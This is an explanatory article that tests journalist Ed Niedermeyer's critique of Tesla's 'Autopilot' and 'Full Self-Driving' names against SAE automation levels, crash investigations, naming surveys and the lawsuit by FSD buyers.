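# Ed Niedermeyer's critique of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

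## What do the two names refer to, and what does Niedermeyer object to?

The American car maker Tesla has sold two driver-assistance packages under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Autopilot, the basic one, kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. FSD costs extra and also follows a route through city streets, stops at lights and makes turns. With either one on, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who covers the car industry, has argued since 2016 that both names overstate what the systems can do, and that drivers who believe the names put themselves and others in danger.

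### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering organization, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself anywhere a person could). Only Levels 2, 4 and 5 are relevant to Niedermeyer's argument.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. If a Tesla on Autopilot is keeping its lane behind a truck on a highway and does not react when the truck stops, the driver must brake.

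At Level 4 the car does all the driving, but only on the roads and in the conditions its makers designed it for, which engineers call its operational design domain. A Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco, for example, arrives with nobody at the wheel. The passenger can fall asleep in the back seat, because the system has to handle whatever comes up or bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The company behind the system is responsible for the driving.

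Level 5 removes the restriction on where and when the car can drive itself. A Level 5 car could carry its sleeping owner across the country and up an unmapped farm track. Nobody has built one, and Niedermeyer said in a January 2022 Current Affairs interview, *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla*, that nobody in the field was even pursuing it.

The scale classifies systems by who has to be watching, not by how well they drive. A Level 2 car may go for an hour without needing help and still be Level 2, because the driver has to keep watching. On most days, a very good Level 2 system and a Level 4 system will feel much the same from the driver's seat. The difference matters when the system makes a mistake, so the driver needs to know before then which kind of system the car has.

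### What Tesla has called its systems

| Date | Name | What it meant for customers | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control, through a software update | 2 |
| October 2016 | Full Self-Driving | A paid option, on sale before the software existed | 2, once features arrived |
| October 2020 | FSD Beta | Unfinished city-street driving for selected owners, later for many more | 2 |
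| Spring 2024 | FSD (Supervised) | The same package, with the driver's duty now in the name | 2 |
| January 2026 | End of Autopilot in the US | New cars come without it; FSD (Supervised) is the package on offer | 2 |

Every system in the table was Level 2 in customers' cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Tesla had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. American buyers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla still aims to deliver full self-driving. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, the company promised in October 2026 to bring unsupervised FSD to customers' cars the following year.

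"Autopilot" is easier to defend than "Full Self-Driving". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the word from aviation, saying in 2013 that autopilot was a good thing to have in planes and that cars should have it too. Aircraft autopilots of that time did part of the work while a trained pilot stayed in charge, and a Level 2 car does roughly the same for its driver. Car buyers, few of whom are pilots, may not understand the word that way. "Full Self-Driving" has no such precedent. In 2016, Tesla could at most defend it as a description of what the hardware would do one day, after more software, testing and regulatory approval.

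### Niedermeyer's work, and Tesla's attack on it

Niedermeyer began writing about cars in 2008, around the time of the GM and Chrysler bailouts, and became editor-in-chief of the blog The Truth About Cars. He later wrote columns for Bloomberg View, Bloomberg's opinion section. His author page at The Drive, a car news site, lists several 2019 articles about Tesla, including one in which he attacked a federal study of Autopilot's safety. He also founded and co-hosts the Autonocast, a podcast about autonomous vehicles.

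Niedermeyer does not oppose self-driving cars. A speaker biography from FreightWaves, a logistics news company, lists him as communications director of Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that explains the technology to the public, and he now runs the programme of the Ride AI Summit, an industry conference. These ties mean that he knows the engineers who work on driverless cars, but also that he associates with Tesla's competitors.

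Niedermeyer says he began looking into Tesla by accident. In 2015, the company was advertising a station in California where a machine would swap a car's empty battery for a full one, and he drove there over a holiday weekend to watch it operate. He told Current Affairs that the station was shut, owners were queuing at the ordinary chargers, and Tesla had brought in extra chargers that ran on diesel generators. How the company handled his questions afterwards convinced him there was more to find.

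Niedermeyer published the research in his book *Ludicrous* (2019), which has a chapter on Autopilot, and he retold the story of its origin in the 2022 interview. In his telling, it starts at Google, which in 2012 tested its own Level 2 system under the name "AutoPilot". The testers soon stopped paying attention and instead ate, put on make-up and used their phones and laptops. Google decided not to release the system and to keep working until it had a Level 4 car that needed no human. Early in 2013, with Tesla close to bankruptcy, Musk negotiated a sale of the company to Google. He dropped the deal after Tesla's shares rose sharply, and immediately began to talk in public about automating driving.

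Niedermeyer concludes that Musk saw what Google had shelved and chose to release it. He infers this from the order of events and cites no document or witness for it in the interview. If he is right, Tesla knew from the outset how people behave when a car does most of the driving.

Tesla has publicly questioned Niedermeyer's motives over a different subject. In June 2016 he reported on his site, the Daily Kanban, that some Model S owners had suspension problems. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla had offered one owner, whose story he linked to, half of a $3,100 repair bill if the owner kept the arrangement confidential. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, called the agreement "troublesome". Tesla replied with a blog post titled "A Grain of Salt". CNNMoney's *Tesla fires back at reports of safety flaws* (2016) recounted that Tesla denied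 both the defect and any attempt to keep owners from complaining to regulators. In the post, Tesla accused Niedermeyer of making the issue up and wondered whether he wanted "a world record for axe-grinding" or whether he or his associates would gain from a fall in its share price. Niedermeyer said in a statement, quoted in Autoextremist's *Issue 1294*, that he had never owned Tesla shares or their derivatives and had no plans to.

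NHTSA found no defect in the suspension, as Brown (2016) noted in an update for the technology site Digital Trends. But Tesla agreed to rewrite its repair agreements to make clear that owners could report safety problems to the government. Fortune's *Tesla to Clarify How Customers May Disclose Problems* (2016) reported that this was enough for the regulator to close the matter.

Tesla's post made one fair point against Niedermeyer by bringing up the "Tesla Death Watch", a series that The Truth About Cars began in May 2008 to count down to the company's collapse. Electrek, a site that covers electric cars, wrote that Niedermeyer ran the series and gave it up in 2010. Tesla did not collapse, which is a reason to be careful with his business forecasts but has little bearing on whether "Full Self-Driving" is a good name for a Level 2 system.

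### The column of 21 October 2016

Four months after that quarrel, Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry hardware good enough for full autonomy. Niedermeyer responded within days in a Bloomberg View column. The column, which survives in IndustryWeek's reprint, *The Only Thing on Autopilot at Tesla Is the Hype Machine* (2016), is the first full statement of his critique.

Niedermeyer opens with the year after Autopilot's release, when customers died with the system on, regulators stepped in, and Tesla retreated to describing Autopilot as an advanced form of driver assistance. He had expected the company to be more careful when it introduced Full Self-Driving.

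Niedermeyer praises the engineering more than his column's title suggests, calling Tesla's system "deeply impressive". He explains that eight cameras covering every direction replace a single forward-facing one, and that the ultrasonic sensors are better, while the single radar is unchanged. He likes the data best. Other companies were learning from small test fleets, while every Tesla on the road could now send back data on conditions that no test fleet would meet. He writes that the news would have been wholly good if Tesla had presented the hardware as one more step towards autonomy.

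Niedermeyer also doubts that the hardware was capable of full self-driving. Independent experts and people at rival companies had told him that it fell short of Level 5, which they thought required more and better radar, several different cameras at each position, and laser sensors with 360-degree coverage. He doesn't name these sources, and the rivals had an obvious interest in criticizing Tesla's hardware. He is also unimpressed by the short, edited video of a Tesla driving itself around the area near the company's headquarters, because graduate students' projects had achieved as much.

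Niedermeyer mainly objects to Tesla calling the package "full self-driving hardware". Tesla also said that a car would cross the country without human help, and hinted that owners would be able to rent out their cars as driverless taxis. Niedermeyer acknowledges that Tesla's website said many of these features still needed validation and approval, but he says the hype obscured this caveat.

Niedermeyer thinks the danger is the expectation gap, the difference between what a driver believes the system can do and what it can do. All his later writing about the names depends on this idea. He says explicitly that this gap, "not technical failures of the system itself", worries critics and regulators. A modest system may be quite safe with a driver who knows its limits, while a much better one may be unsafe if the driver thinks it needs no watching.

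Musk had told reporters that anyone whose negative article put people off autonomous vehicles was "killing people". Niedermeyer accepts that human drivers are dangerous and that automation could save lives, but denies that this answers the criticism that people trust the system too much. His example is Joshua Brown, an Ohio man who had died earlier that year in a Tesla on Autopilot. Investigators found a DVD player in the wreck, and many people took it as a sign that Brown believed the car could drive itself. This is weak evidence, because the DVD player doesn't establish what Brown was doing when he crashed, let alone that the word "Autopilot" had led him to believe the car could drive itself.

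Niedermeyer then offers two guesses about Tesla's motive. He thinks the simplest explanation is prestige, since Tesla looks like the leader in the race to autonomy if people believe its cars are already autonomous. The other is that Tesla wanted sales. It had been cutting prices to meet its delivery target for the year, and new hardware with such a name would make every older Tesla look obsolete to buyers keen on autonomy.

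Niedermeyer ends by demanding that Tesla limit its public statements and sales strategy to what each update can do at the time. Until it does, he considers the company, rather than the press or the regulators, the greatest threat to a technology that could save lives.

### Four claims to test

Niedermeyer's second book on Tesla, *Elon Take the Wheel*, came out on 1 December 2026. The podcast Left Anchor released an episode with the same title that day, in which the hosts described the book as arguing that Musk's approach had been "fundamentally dishonest, impossible, and highly dangerous from the start". Those three accusations and the complaint about the names need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

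Niedermeyer's mildest objection is that the names overstate what the systems do. One can test this by comparing the ordinary meaning of each name with the product's SAE automation level, and the result may differ between "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In California, the question went to a state agency and a judge.

The claim that the names cause misuse is much harder to establish than the claim that they are inaccurate, because a name can be wrong without changing what anyone does at the wheel. In the 2022 interview, Niedermeyer described supervising a Level 2 car as a vigilance task, in which the driver watches a machine that rarely fails and must be ready to take over at once. He said that everyone who does this for long enough will drift off, including good drivers. If so, some of the inattention would occur under any name, and the question is how much the name adds. He also said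 that FSD Beta had so far caused no crash because it drove so badly that nobody could trust it for a second. By that account, the name Full Self-Driving had not made those drivers complacent.

Niedermeyer did not use the word "fraud" in his 2016 column, but by 2022 he was using it freely. He said in an interview that Autopilot was dangerous, but that Tesla crossed into "unambiguous fraud" with Full Self-Driving. He objects that Musk raised money for a very risky project from ordinary car buyers, who could not judge its chances, when he should have gone to professional investors. Fraud in the usual sense also depends on what the seller knew and intended. Niedermeyer said in the same interview that Musk "didn't set out to defraud people", so the charge has to rest on what Tesla knew as it kept selling Full Self-Driving over the years.

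Finally, Niedermeyer claims that the hardware could not deliver full self-driving. In 2016 he reported that the sensors on that year's cars fell short of Level 5. By 2022, after Tesla had begun to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, he was making the broader claim that the whole project was a fantasy. He argued that such a system makes probable guesses about its surroundings, and that the serious companies make those guesses dependable by confining their cars to a limited domain, which Tesla refused to do. If a future Tesla with better cameras and a faster computer drives itself everywhere, the broader claim would be wrong. The narrower claim about the 2016 cars could still be true, and it is the one that matters to people who paid for Full Self-Driving that year.

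## Do the names make drivers misuse the systems?

Niedermeyer thinks that drivers of a Level 2 car would become inattentive under any name, and that Tesla's names make this worse. His argument depends on both claims, because an overblown name would do little harm if people could watch a machine for hours without tiring, and a better name wouldn't help if drivers' beliefs about the car had no effect on their attention.

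### Why drivers stop watching

The first half of Niedermeyer's argument is about vigilance. In a 2022 interview with Current Affairs, he said that people are worse at watching a car drive than at driving it. The danger comes when a driver's attention lapses in a situation the system can't handle, and he compared the drivers to people playing roulette. Taking over is also harder than pressing a button when a light turns red, because the driver has to work out what is happening around the car and then steer or brake correctly, perhaps after an hour of doing neither.

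Niedermeyer thinks the dead driver's distraction was predictable and that Tesla should have designed for it, whereas the company and its fans tend to blame the driver for choosing to be distracted.

In Niedermeyer's argument, the names worsen an existing problem of driver inattention. A driver who believes that the car can drive itself has less reason to keep watching, and may look away sooner, for longer or on a worse road. Niedermeyer accused Tesla of "actively inducing people into that distraction". Testing whether the names have this effect would require comparing drivers who use the same system under different names, which crash reports alone can't do.

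### What crash investigators found

Joshua Brown died in Florida in 2016 when his Model S, driving on Autopilot, hit the side of a truck's trailer that was crossing a divided road. Niedermeyer returned to the crash in a March 2019 article for The Drive, *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Pricing Controversy Misses The Point*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had found that two features of Autopilot's design contributed to Brown's death. Drivers could switch the system on where Tesla itself said it wasn't safe, and the car did too little to check that they were paying attention.

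At the time, Tesla monitored drivers with a sensor that detected whether they were applying force to the steering wheel. Drivers had found ways to fool it, and it worked poorly on long, straight roads. Citing Wall Street Journal reporting, Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that Tesla employees had asked for something better, such as a camera, and that Musk refused because of the cost.

Two later deaths looked similar. Walter Huang died in California in March 2018 when his Model X, running on Autopilot, hit a stationary object. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* recounted that the NTSB blamed both the system and his over-reliance on it. Jeremy Banner died in Florida in March 2019 when his Model 3 went under a tractor-trailer with Autopilot on and no hands detected on the wheel.

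The name was not one of the two design faults in the Brown case. One board member, Christopher Hart, raised it in a comment separate from the board's findings, worrying that drivers in general would conclude from the word "autopilot" that "they need not pay any attention to the driving task". Niedermeyer's preferred comparison in 2019 was Cadillac's Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that works only on mapped highways and uses a camera to follow the driver's gaze. If those two protections would have saved Brown, they would have saved him even if the system was still called Autopilot. The crashes are good evidence for Niedermeyer's complaint about the design, but much weaker evidence for his complaint about the name.

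### What people believe when they hear the names

The cleanest test of the name alone is a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Teoh works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The survey used five names: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver heard two of them, picked at random, with no car brand or description of the system, and was asked which activities would be safe with each system on.

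More people thought each activity was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with at most 33 percent for any other name. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3 percent for the other names. Because people were assigned names at random, the word itself must account for the difference. The result also weakens Musk's defence that aircraft have autopilots too, because many drivers evidently don't understand the word as a pilot would.

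Tesla replied that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that an institute opposed to "Autopilot" should presumably object to "automobile" too. The first point is fair, because Teoh measured what people guess from the name alone, whereas owners have also seen the manual, the on-screen warnings and the car's mistakes.

*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 2,186 people across the UK, conducted in March 2025 for the country's transport department. Thirty-five percent wrongly thought that a driver may take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 32 percent thought the same of Full Self-Driving, compared with 22 percent for "Co-pilot", a name that suggests a helper. However, 81 percent knew that the driver may not sleep or drink alcohol with Autopilot on.

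The researchers also asked how much legal responsibility the person in the driver's seat has. The right answer for all five names below is full responsibility. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Name | Wrong answer | Didn't know | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 32% | 23% | about 45% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 31% | 22% | about 47% |
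| Autopilot | 30% | 25% | about 45% |
| SuperCruise | 25% | 34% | about 41% |
| BlueCruise | 22% | 40% | about 38% |

Tesla's names drew the most wrong answers and also the most right ones. People knew less about Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' SuperCruise, and more of them said they didn't know. The wrong answers give Niedermeyer some support, since a driver who is sure of something false is probably more dangerous than one who knows to check. But the results don't show that Tesla's names leave the public with less knowledge overall. Adding "(Supervised)" barely changed the answers about responsibility, although Moss and colleagues found fewer errors with it when they asked about particular activities, such as using a phone.

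### From belief to behaviour

People's answers by telephone may have little to do with how they drive. Niedermeyer's main evidence on behaviour is a study from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity tied to the American motoring clubs. He said in 2022 that researchers gave two groups the same system, telling one that it was "autonodrive", which was "basically self-driving", and the other that it was there to assist them. The first group, he said, used it less safely.

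*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports a study of 90 drivers recruited around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, and the researchers hid the badges. Half the drivers learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" and half as "DriveAssist", from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. They then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of quiet Maryland freeway with a researcher beside them, and filled in another questionnaire.

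The two groups' training differed in much more than the system's name. The AutonoDrive guide had a picture of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the driver in the DriveAssist guide kept hers near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. The AutonoDrive demonstrator vouched for the car's reliability and threw up his hands to show that it was steering. Both groups received the same safety information, and nobody told the AutonoDrive group that the car could drive itself. After the training, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road at all times.

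Even so, the AutonoDrive group expected much more of the car. They were more confident that it would handle each of the questionnaire's eight near-collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, though the system could not handle most of them. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. On the road, they had their hands off the wheel 88 percent of the time and their feet off the pedals 70 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 54 percent for the DriveAssist group.

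Super Cruise lets drivers do both of those things, so doing them is a sign of confidence rather than misuse. The closest thing to a safety test came when the car reached the end of its mapped road and handed back control without warning. Twenty-three percent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6 percent of the DriveAssist group. But the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers tested it using the four-second limit they had set beforehand. They had also often told slow drivers to take over. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the AutonoDrive group "used it less safely."

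The study also cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the briefing, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge. It is better evidence about marketing as a whole, which may be more realistic to test because Tesla's drivers encounter the name together with videos and Musk's remarks. After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, yet the group still overestimated the system, so recognizing that a name is exaggerated may not be enough to cancel its effect.

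A German experiment has a similar limitation. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 staff of a federal road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. Some saw plain names such as "Assisted Mode", with reminders of what the driver had to do. Others saw advertising-style names such as "Premium Cruise", without reminders. The first group correctly answered 73 percent of the questions about their own role, and the second group 50 percent. But more than half of the first group said they had relied on the reminders, so the names may have contributed little. The two groups did about equally well when asked which activities were allowed.

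Tesla could come closer to an answer than any of these researchers by comparing drivers' attention across countries. Its cars monitor whether drivers are looking at the road, and drivers in different countries use similar software under different names. Electrek (2026) reported in May that the company now calls FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China. The comparison would have to account for differences in traffic, rules and software versions, but it would cover real owners over months of driving.

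### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, coined the word "autonowashing" for what Niedermeyer objects to. She modeled it on "greenwashing", in which a company advertises itself as kinder to the environment than it is. In the definition Gizmodo quotes, autonowashing is the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and what it can do, including how much human supervision it needs.

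Her 2020 paper on the subject explains how overselling could cause crashes. She told The Next Web in *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020) that drivers' trust becomes "miscalibrated" when they wrongly think they understand the car. Names are one of several causes. She also criticized journalists who repeat manufacturers' terms and a 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertisement for a car that could supposedly drive itself. The company withdrew the advertisement after complaints. Her remedies include common names across the industry, better education and proper monitoring of the driver, which she called "the final step in calibrating trust".

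Dixon gives Niedermeyer a vocabulary and a plausible mechanism, but she doesn't measure how many crashes a name causes. She coined the word in reply to a tweet by Alex Roy, a colleague of Niedermeyer's, and was a guest on Niedermeyer's podcast, the Autonocast. Their agreement is therefore less independent than it looks, though that doesn't make her wrong.

### Owners as test drivers

Tesla released FSD Beta to a small number of owners in October 2020. Musk called them "expert and careful drivers" and promised a slow rollout, with wide release by the end of that year. Tesla began to admit owners whose cars had recorded good driving in autumn 2021, but didn't open the software to every North American customer who had paid for it until November 2022. By February 2023 about 363,000 cars had it.

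Niedermeyer objected that these owners were doing a professional's job. A company testing a prototype driverless car normally puts a trained safety driver behind the wheel. He told Current Affairs that the training takes weeks and often months, and that industry guidelines call for classroom, simulator and track work before anyone goes on a public road. SAE's J3018 is voluntary guidance of this kind. Tesla instead looked at an owner's driving record, and Niedermeyer argued that a good driver isn't necessarily good at supervising a machine. He credited safety drivers alone with keeping the number of people killed by experimental cars to one, Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018.

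The Herzberg case is also awkward for him, because Uber's car had a safety driver, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. Niedermeyer replies that companies took the safety driver's role more seriously after Herzberg's death, but if nobody is immune to inattention, training can only delay it.

Tesla warned its testers on the car's screen that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must not become complacent. Axios noted that some of them still posted videos of themselves driving with their hands off the wheel. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, predicted that the "deceptive" name would lead to more crashes and deaths. Greg Brannon of AAA, who was leading an effort to standardize such names, told Fortune (2020) that drivers expect too much of a system when its name overstates what it can do. Fortune added that Tesla's continual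 improvements to the system also confuse drivers, as do Musk's repeated claims that it will soon need no supervision.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, where Niedermeyer has been communications director, also said that having untrained consumers test unfinished software on public roads is dangerous. Its members include companies developing driverless cars, so its statement isn't independent support for his view.

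Tesla later added safeguards. From 2021 it used the camera inside the car to watch the driver, and it took FSD Beta away from people who repeatedly ignored the alarms. One owner wrote in a comment at The Autopian, a car site, that an inattentive driver got flashing red lights and then a "strike", and that a driver with a handful of strikes lost access. He believed he had received his own strikes for pulling down the brim of his hat against the morning sun.

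Niedermeyer explained the lack of crashes in early 2022 by saying that the software was too bad for anyone to trust. If he is right, drivers should find it harder to keep watching as the software improves. Electrek, which is scathing about the name, now ranks FSD among the more capable driver-assistance systems, but FSD still requires the driver to watch all the time. By Niedermeyer's reasoning, it is more dangerous now than it was in early 2022, unless its errors have fallen faster than the driver's attention.

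### Complacency, statistics and Level 2 itself

In May 2018, Musk gave investors a different account of the crashes. He said that serious accidents almost always involve an experienced user, and that the issue is "more one of complacency". In his view, these drivers understood Autopilot fairly well but had grown too used to it. If he is right, renaming the system would help little, because the drivers most at risk no longer rely on its name to understand it.

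The AAA study suggests that experience with a system can make drivers overestimate it. The DriveAssist drivers had been given a modest name and a careful briefing, but an uneventful half-hour drive undid part of their effect. The drivers became more confident about five of the eight near-collisions, and the share who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight bend rose from 27 to 62 percent. In the British survey, 43 percent of people who had driven with some form of driver assistance thought that Autopilot lets them take their hands off the wheel, compared with 29 percent of others. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so experience may not be the whole reason.

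Experience can also reduce drivers' trust when the system visibly fails. Singer and Jenness cite an earlier simulator experiment with 51 people, in which those who had heard an exaggerated account of adaptive cruise control ended up trusting it least. The Maryland drivers seldom saw the Cadillac make a mistake. An inflated name is probably most harmful on a system that works well for weeks, because nothing corrects the driver's first impression.

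In response to Musk, Niedermeyer said he could not see the distinction. In the same remarks, Musk had said that these drivers think "they know more about Autopilot than they do", which is very close to the expectation gap. The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix, because clearer names help drivers who have misunderstood the system, while a driver who understands it but has grown careless needs a car that detects inattention.

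Tesla also points to its manuals, which tell drivers to stay alert, and to its published figures, in which cars on Autopilot travel much farther between crashes than the average American car. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and in cars that are newer than average. Niedermeyer asked how the system could be safer than any human driver and yet depend completely on a human driver. This is less of a contradiction than he suggests, because a person and a machine together could be safer than the person alone. But even a good average wouldn't settle whether the name causes misuse, because the same system might be safer still if its drivers expected less of it.

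The most fundamental objection is in *The Reported Criminal Probe Against Tesla's Self-Driving Claims Is Really A Critique*, an article in The Autopian. It agrees that Tesla oversold its system, citing a 2016 company video whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". But it argues that all Level 2 systems share a flaw, which grows as they improve because the driver has less to do. Its example is a newspaper journalist who tried General Motors' Super Cruise and wrote that the driver only has to keep looking forward. The journalist was using a system without Tesla's names, but still missed that the driver must be ready to drive at any moment.

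Niedermeyer's vigilance argument supports the same conclusion. If every driver eventually stops paying attention, then "Tesla Assisted Driving" will have inattentive drivers too, and the name can only change how soon and how badly their attention lapses. He can consistently hold that Level 2 is risky under any name and that Tesla has made it riskier, but he can't blame the name for every Autopilot death.

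### Who is to blame when the driver looks away?

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault for one such crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The award against Tesla, including punitive damages, was about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so was overriding the car's speed control.

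Tesla has long said that the driver is responsible at all times. The jury found Tesla partly at fault, but found McGee twice as much at fault as the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers attacked the name "Autopilot" at the trial. But the jurors held Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn, which did not require them to decide what the name had led McGee to believe.

In August 2026 the consultancy Renascence reported, in *Tesla FSD Speeding Tickets*, that Tesla owners were contesting fines by arguing that FSD or Autopilot had been driving, and were losing. Renascence blamed the gap between the product's name and the law. But drivers facing a fine have an obvious reason to blame the car, so the excuse is poor evidence of what they believed at the time.

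## Was it honest to sell Full Self-Driving before the cars could do it?

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving in October 2016, before it had finished the software. Taking payment in advance can be honest if buyers know what is missing and the seller has good reason to think it can deliver the rest. Whether Niedermeyer's charge of fraud holds therefore depends on what Tesla promised and what it knew at the time.

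### What Tesla told buyers

In *All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware*, Tesla (2016) announced on 19 October that every new car would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and would be substantially safer than a human driver. The new computer was more than 40 times as powerful as the old one, but the new cars could at first do less than older Teslas. They lacked automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control, which Tesla would switch on later by software update.

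At that day's press conference, Musk went further, saying that the cars had the cameras and computing power for Level 5 and that by the end of 2017 Tesla would demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch". Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted both remarks in *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit by FSD buyers. She noted that Tesla did not dispute that it still had not provided the cross-country capability.

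On its order page, Tesla said FSD would work in "almost all circumstances" and that it believed the system would be at least twice as safe as the average driver. Korosec (2016), in *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters*, reported that Tesla still had to validate the software and regulators had to approve it. It was unclear when customers would get the feature. Owners could earn money from a self-driving Tesla only through a future "Tesla Network", with details to follow in 2017.

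Neither caveat covered the hardware, which Tesla described as already good enough, so a careful buyer could conclude that the car lacked only software and regulatory approval.

### The promotional video

The 2016 video, with its caption that the person in the driver's seat was there for legal reasons, made the software look close to ready too. The Autopian's *Tesla’s Faked 2016 Autopilot Video* quotes a Reuters account of testimony about how Tesla made the video, given by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of Autopilot software. The car used a 3D map to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the aim was to show what Tesla could build, not "what was available for customers in 2016".

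Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that Tesla had driven about 500 miles to film the video, and that the system had disengaged every 3.3 miles, which works out at about 150 times. He took the figures from a report published in California in 2017, and called the video "fundamentally deceptive".

Elluswamy's explanation would be a good one if Tesla had included it in the video. Lin still dismissed the buyers' claim over the video. They had not alleged that its description was false, since the car was driving itself, and the video gave no date by which customers' cars would do the same.

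### What buyers paid, and what one of them got

In 2016, FSD cost $3,000 on top of $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of highway and parking features. The price of FSD peaked at $15,000 in 2022 and fell to $8,000 in 2024, according to Bove (2026), in *Customers lament Tesla’s move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars*. Around the same time, Tesla cut the monthly subscription from $199 to $99. It stopped selling FSD outright on 14 February 2026, so new customers can only subscribe. (Bove gives a launch price of $5,000, but the court's account of a purchase in early 2017 has $3,000.)

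These prices don't all cover the same features, because FSD later included everything in Enhanced Autopilot. A buyer in 2024 paid $8,000 for FSD, the same as a buyer in 2016 paid for both packages.

Musk defended the price increases by calling FSD an "appreciating asset". In July 2019 he argued that a self-driving Tesla should be worth $100,000 to $200,000, because people would use it for about 60 hours a week instead of 12. But the price of FSD fell from $15,000 in 2022 to just over half that two years later.

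Thomas LoSavio, who leads the buyers' lawsuit, paid the full $8,000 for the driver-assistance options on a new Model S in early 2017. He says he had read the hardware claim on Tesla's website and in its newsletter. Musk's cross-country promise led him to expect the software within a year or two.

Tesla has since released many of the features listed in the two packages, including automatic parking, highway navigation, responses to stop signs and traffic lights, and steering on city streets, but all of them require a supervising driver. In March 2019, Musk also promised FSD buyers a free upgrade to a new computer, now called Hardware 3, in a post that Teslarati quotes. He has since admitted that Hardware 3 cannot run FSD unsupervised. Almost ten years after paying, an owner in LoSavio's position has a driver-assistance system and a vague offer of a discount on another Tesla.

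California law sets restitution at the price paid minus the value received. The buyers' expert values the delivered features at nothing, which would entitle LoSavio to the full $3,000 he paid for FSD. If a court decided the driver assistance was worth $2,000, he would get $1,000. Tesla disputes that the features are worthless.

### Niedermeyer's charge of fraud

In *Tesla Adjusts Pricing As Markets Weigh “Full Self-Driving” Promise* (2019), Niedermeyer argued that Tesla's car sales, at their current prices and volumes, depended on the promise of Full Self-Driving. An independent order tracker suggested that more than 68 percent of recent buyers had chosen the option. If Tesla failed to deliver, he wrote, it would have to refund millions of dollars and might lose more than half its sales, which could destroy the company. He also thought a fully autonomous (Level 5) Tesla would be "a license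 to print money" if the company managed to build one.

Neither has happened. Tesla missed the 2020 target he was writing about, but has survived without giving buyers a general refund. According to Bove, its finance chief said in October 2025 that only about 12 percent of the fleet used paid FSD. That figure covers cars of all ages, so it doesn't disprove the 2019 estimate for new orders, but it makes Tesla look less dependent on FSD buyers than Niedermeyer thought.

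By 2022, Niedermeyer was writing less about Tesla's risks and more about the buyers'. The law lets wealthy, "accredited" investors make risky bets that it shields ordinary people from, on the theory that these investors understand the risks. He argued that Musk had used the public to fund that kind of bet. The comparison is good, and he could have taken it further. A venture capitalist who backs a risky project gets a share of the company if it succeeds, whereas an FSD buyer gets only the product, which they paid for years in advance.

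This makes the sale look unfair, but fraud also requires a false statement and a seller who knew it was false. The 2016 hardware claim now looks false, since Tesla had to replace the computer and the replacement wasn't good enough either. It is much less clear whether Musk knew that in 2016. Outside experts doubted the hardware, but he may have believed what he said.

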